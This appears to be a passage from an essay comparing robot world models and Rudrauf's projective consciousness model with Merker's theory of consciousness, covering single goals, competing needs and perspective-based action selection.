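*Action Images* (2026) contrasts this joint approach with an older two-stage one, in which a video model first predicts what the camera will see and a second step works out the movements that would produce it. Suppose someone asks the robot for the red cup, and the predicted video shows the arm reaching around a bottle. The video model has already determined the arm's route, and the second step only translates it into commands.

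*Action Images* removes the need for a translator by representing the arm's movements as pictures from several viewpoints, so the video network can generate the commands in the same form as the scene. *Zero-WAM* (2026), a newer system, can take its instruction from a video of a person doing the task. The paper also cites a project that trains such models on first-person recordings of people, which would bring the viewpoint closer to the one Merker describes.

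Of the four arrangements, this one comes closest to choosing an agent's next action within a simulation. The result also goes to the motors, so the model has something like a premotor output. But the simulation mainly shows a desirable future. When told to lift a cup, the model may generate a view of the cup already in the robot's hand, which the next camera image has to correct if the cup slips. Merker's reality space would show the cup where it is now, along with the need that makes it worth reaching for.

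### What a single goal leaves out

All these systems can choose how to reach a goal, but the goal comes from outside the part that chooses the movements.

| System | Form of the goal | What changes the goal |
|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2 | An instruction | A user, or a Gemini model that sets tasks |
| Dreamer 4 | A code for one task | A fixed sequence of tasks |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | A picture of the result | A fixed number of steps, when it picks up and places an object |
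| *Zero-WAM* | A video of a person doing the task | Whoever supplies the video |

Merker's selection triangle is based on his assumption that several needs compete for one body. An agent with a single goal doesn't have to rank its needs, but the other two corners of the triangle still apply, because the best object to approach depends on where the agent's body is and how it can move.

In the earlier example, the better choice changed from water to food once the animal turned around. An agent with the fixed goal "reach the water" would still go for the water.

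Changing the goal on a schedule doesn't solve this. To pick up an object and place it elsewhere, V-JEPA 2-AC works towards one goal picture for 4 steps, then a second for 10 and a third for 4. An animal on a similar schedule would stop drinking after a set time, even if it was still thirsty.

*Minecraft* players also get hungry, and a bar on the screen shows how hungry they are. A policy like Dreamer 4's could learn to eat if hunger made its task harder. Food would then be a means of getting diamonds, rather than a need of the agent's own that competed with that goal.

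Engineers could give an agent competing needs without a new theory. In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin described an agent whose reward depends on how far several internal quantities, such as water and body temperature, are from their ideal levels. A drink is worth more to this agent when it is short of water. A policy like Dreamer 4's, if trained with such rewards, would have to weigh one need against another.

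A number labelled "thirst" might not be a real need, because nothing bad happens to the computer when the number rises. This would be a serious objection for someone who, like Seth, ties experience to being alive. But in Merker's texts, needs only have to influence what happens in the reality space, and a number could do that.

### The projective consciousness model

The projective consciousness model is the formal theory closest to Merker's idea. David Rudrauf, the philosopher Kenneth Williford and others developed it to describe how experience presents the world from a point of view. In their theory, the brain has an unconscious model of the world, which records where things are without favouring any viewpoint. A space they call the "field of consciousness" transforms this record into a scene in perspective.

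Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the subjective perspective of consciousness*, turned the theory into a program that controls simulated agents. The program places the agent at the origin and represents only what is in front of it. If an object is x to the side, y up and z ahead, its position in the field is

φ(x, y, z) = (x, y, z) ÷ (cz + 1)

The constant c, which was 0.1 in the simulations, controls how strongly the field compresses distance. At that value, an object 10 units ahead appears at half its size, and one 30 units ahead appears at a quarter. Anything very far away appears at a depth of almost 10 units.

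The model needs this geometry because apparent size influences choice. Rudrauf and colleagues cite evidence that people's fear of an object such as a snake falls roughly in inverse proportion to its distance. They assume that the same is true of things people like. The perceived value of an object is

μ = wp + (1 − w) × 0.5

where p is the agent's preference from 0 to 1, and 0.5 is neutral. The weight w is larger when the object looks bigger and is nearer the centre of attention. The table uses two preferences from the simulations, but the weights are invented.

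| Weight of the object in the field | Liked cube (p = 0.75) | Disliked cube (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Far away, w = 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Close, w = 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.26 |

The agent can improve its situation by moving closer to the liked cube or further from the disliked one. It also tries to reduce uncertainty, which is higher for things that are distant or away from its line of sight, so it has a reason to turn and look. For each sequence of moves the agent could make, the program computes how the field would look and how far it would be from an ideal state of high value and low uncertainty. The agent then makes the first move of the sequence that would bring it closest to that ideal.

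Rudrauf and colleagues tested an agent that started in front of a disliked cube with a liked one behind it. They ran 100 trials from different starting positions and varied how many moves the agent looked ahead. Agents that looked three moves ahead got closer to the liked cube than those that looked one move ahead. They went around the disliked cube, accepting a worse view for a while.

In the other three tests, the agent also took account of a second agent's point of view:

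- When the second agent's preferences could influence its own, it joined the other at that agent's favourite cube.
- When it was set to assume that the other disliked it and was always watching, it stayed away from the cube it liked.
- When the cubes changed places while the other agent was facing away, it went to the preferred cube, because it predicted that the other would go to the wrong one.

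Rudrauf and colleagues demonstrated the results with two Cozmo robots, which are small toy vehicles. The program was too slow to control them live because it examined every possible path to the chosen depth. The researchers therefore ran the simulations first and then had the robots replay the movements.

The tests show that a scene in perspective can guide sensible behaviour, but they don't show that the behaviour requires one. Apparent size in the model depends on distance and direction, so another program could compute the same values directly from the unconscious record and make the same choices. Rudrauf and colleagues accept that other algorithms could produce these behaviours, but they wanted a model that works the way experience seems to, not the most efficient controller.

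The model shares more with Merker's 2007 account than the engineering systems do. It has a viewpoint at the origin, and several likes and dislikes compete for control of one body. But the likes are fixed or come from other agents, and reaching the liked cube doesn't satisfy them the way drinking satisfies thirst. The agent also chooses by imagining alternatives, which Merker says is not part of his simulation's function.

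On the layout reading, the model has the same difficulty as video games. It stores positions in fixed coordinates and converts them to the agent's viewpoint, and Rudrauf and colleagues compare the agent's frame of reference to a camera in computer graphics. On the interface reading, the model differs from most games because the agent's preferences help determine which view the agent moves towards.

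Rudrauf and colleagues deny that running their model is enough to make their agents conscious. They think that the model captures essential properties of consciousness, and that its principles could also be said to govern the agents' behaviour. They consider it an open question, which science may never answer, which physical or computational conditions produce experience. If Merker's bolder view of devices is right, a programmer who completed the format would have made something conscious, even if the programmer meant only to model consciousness.
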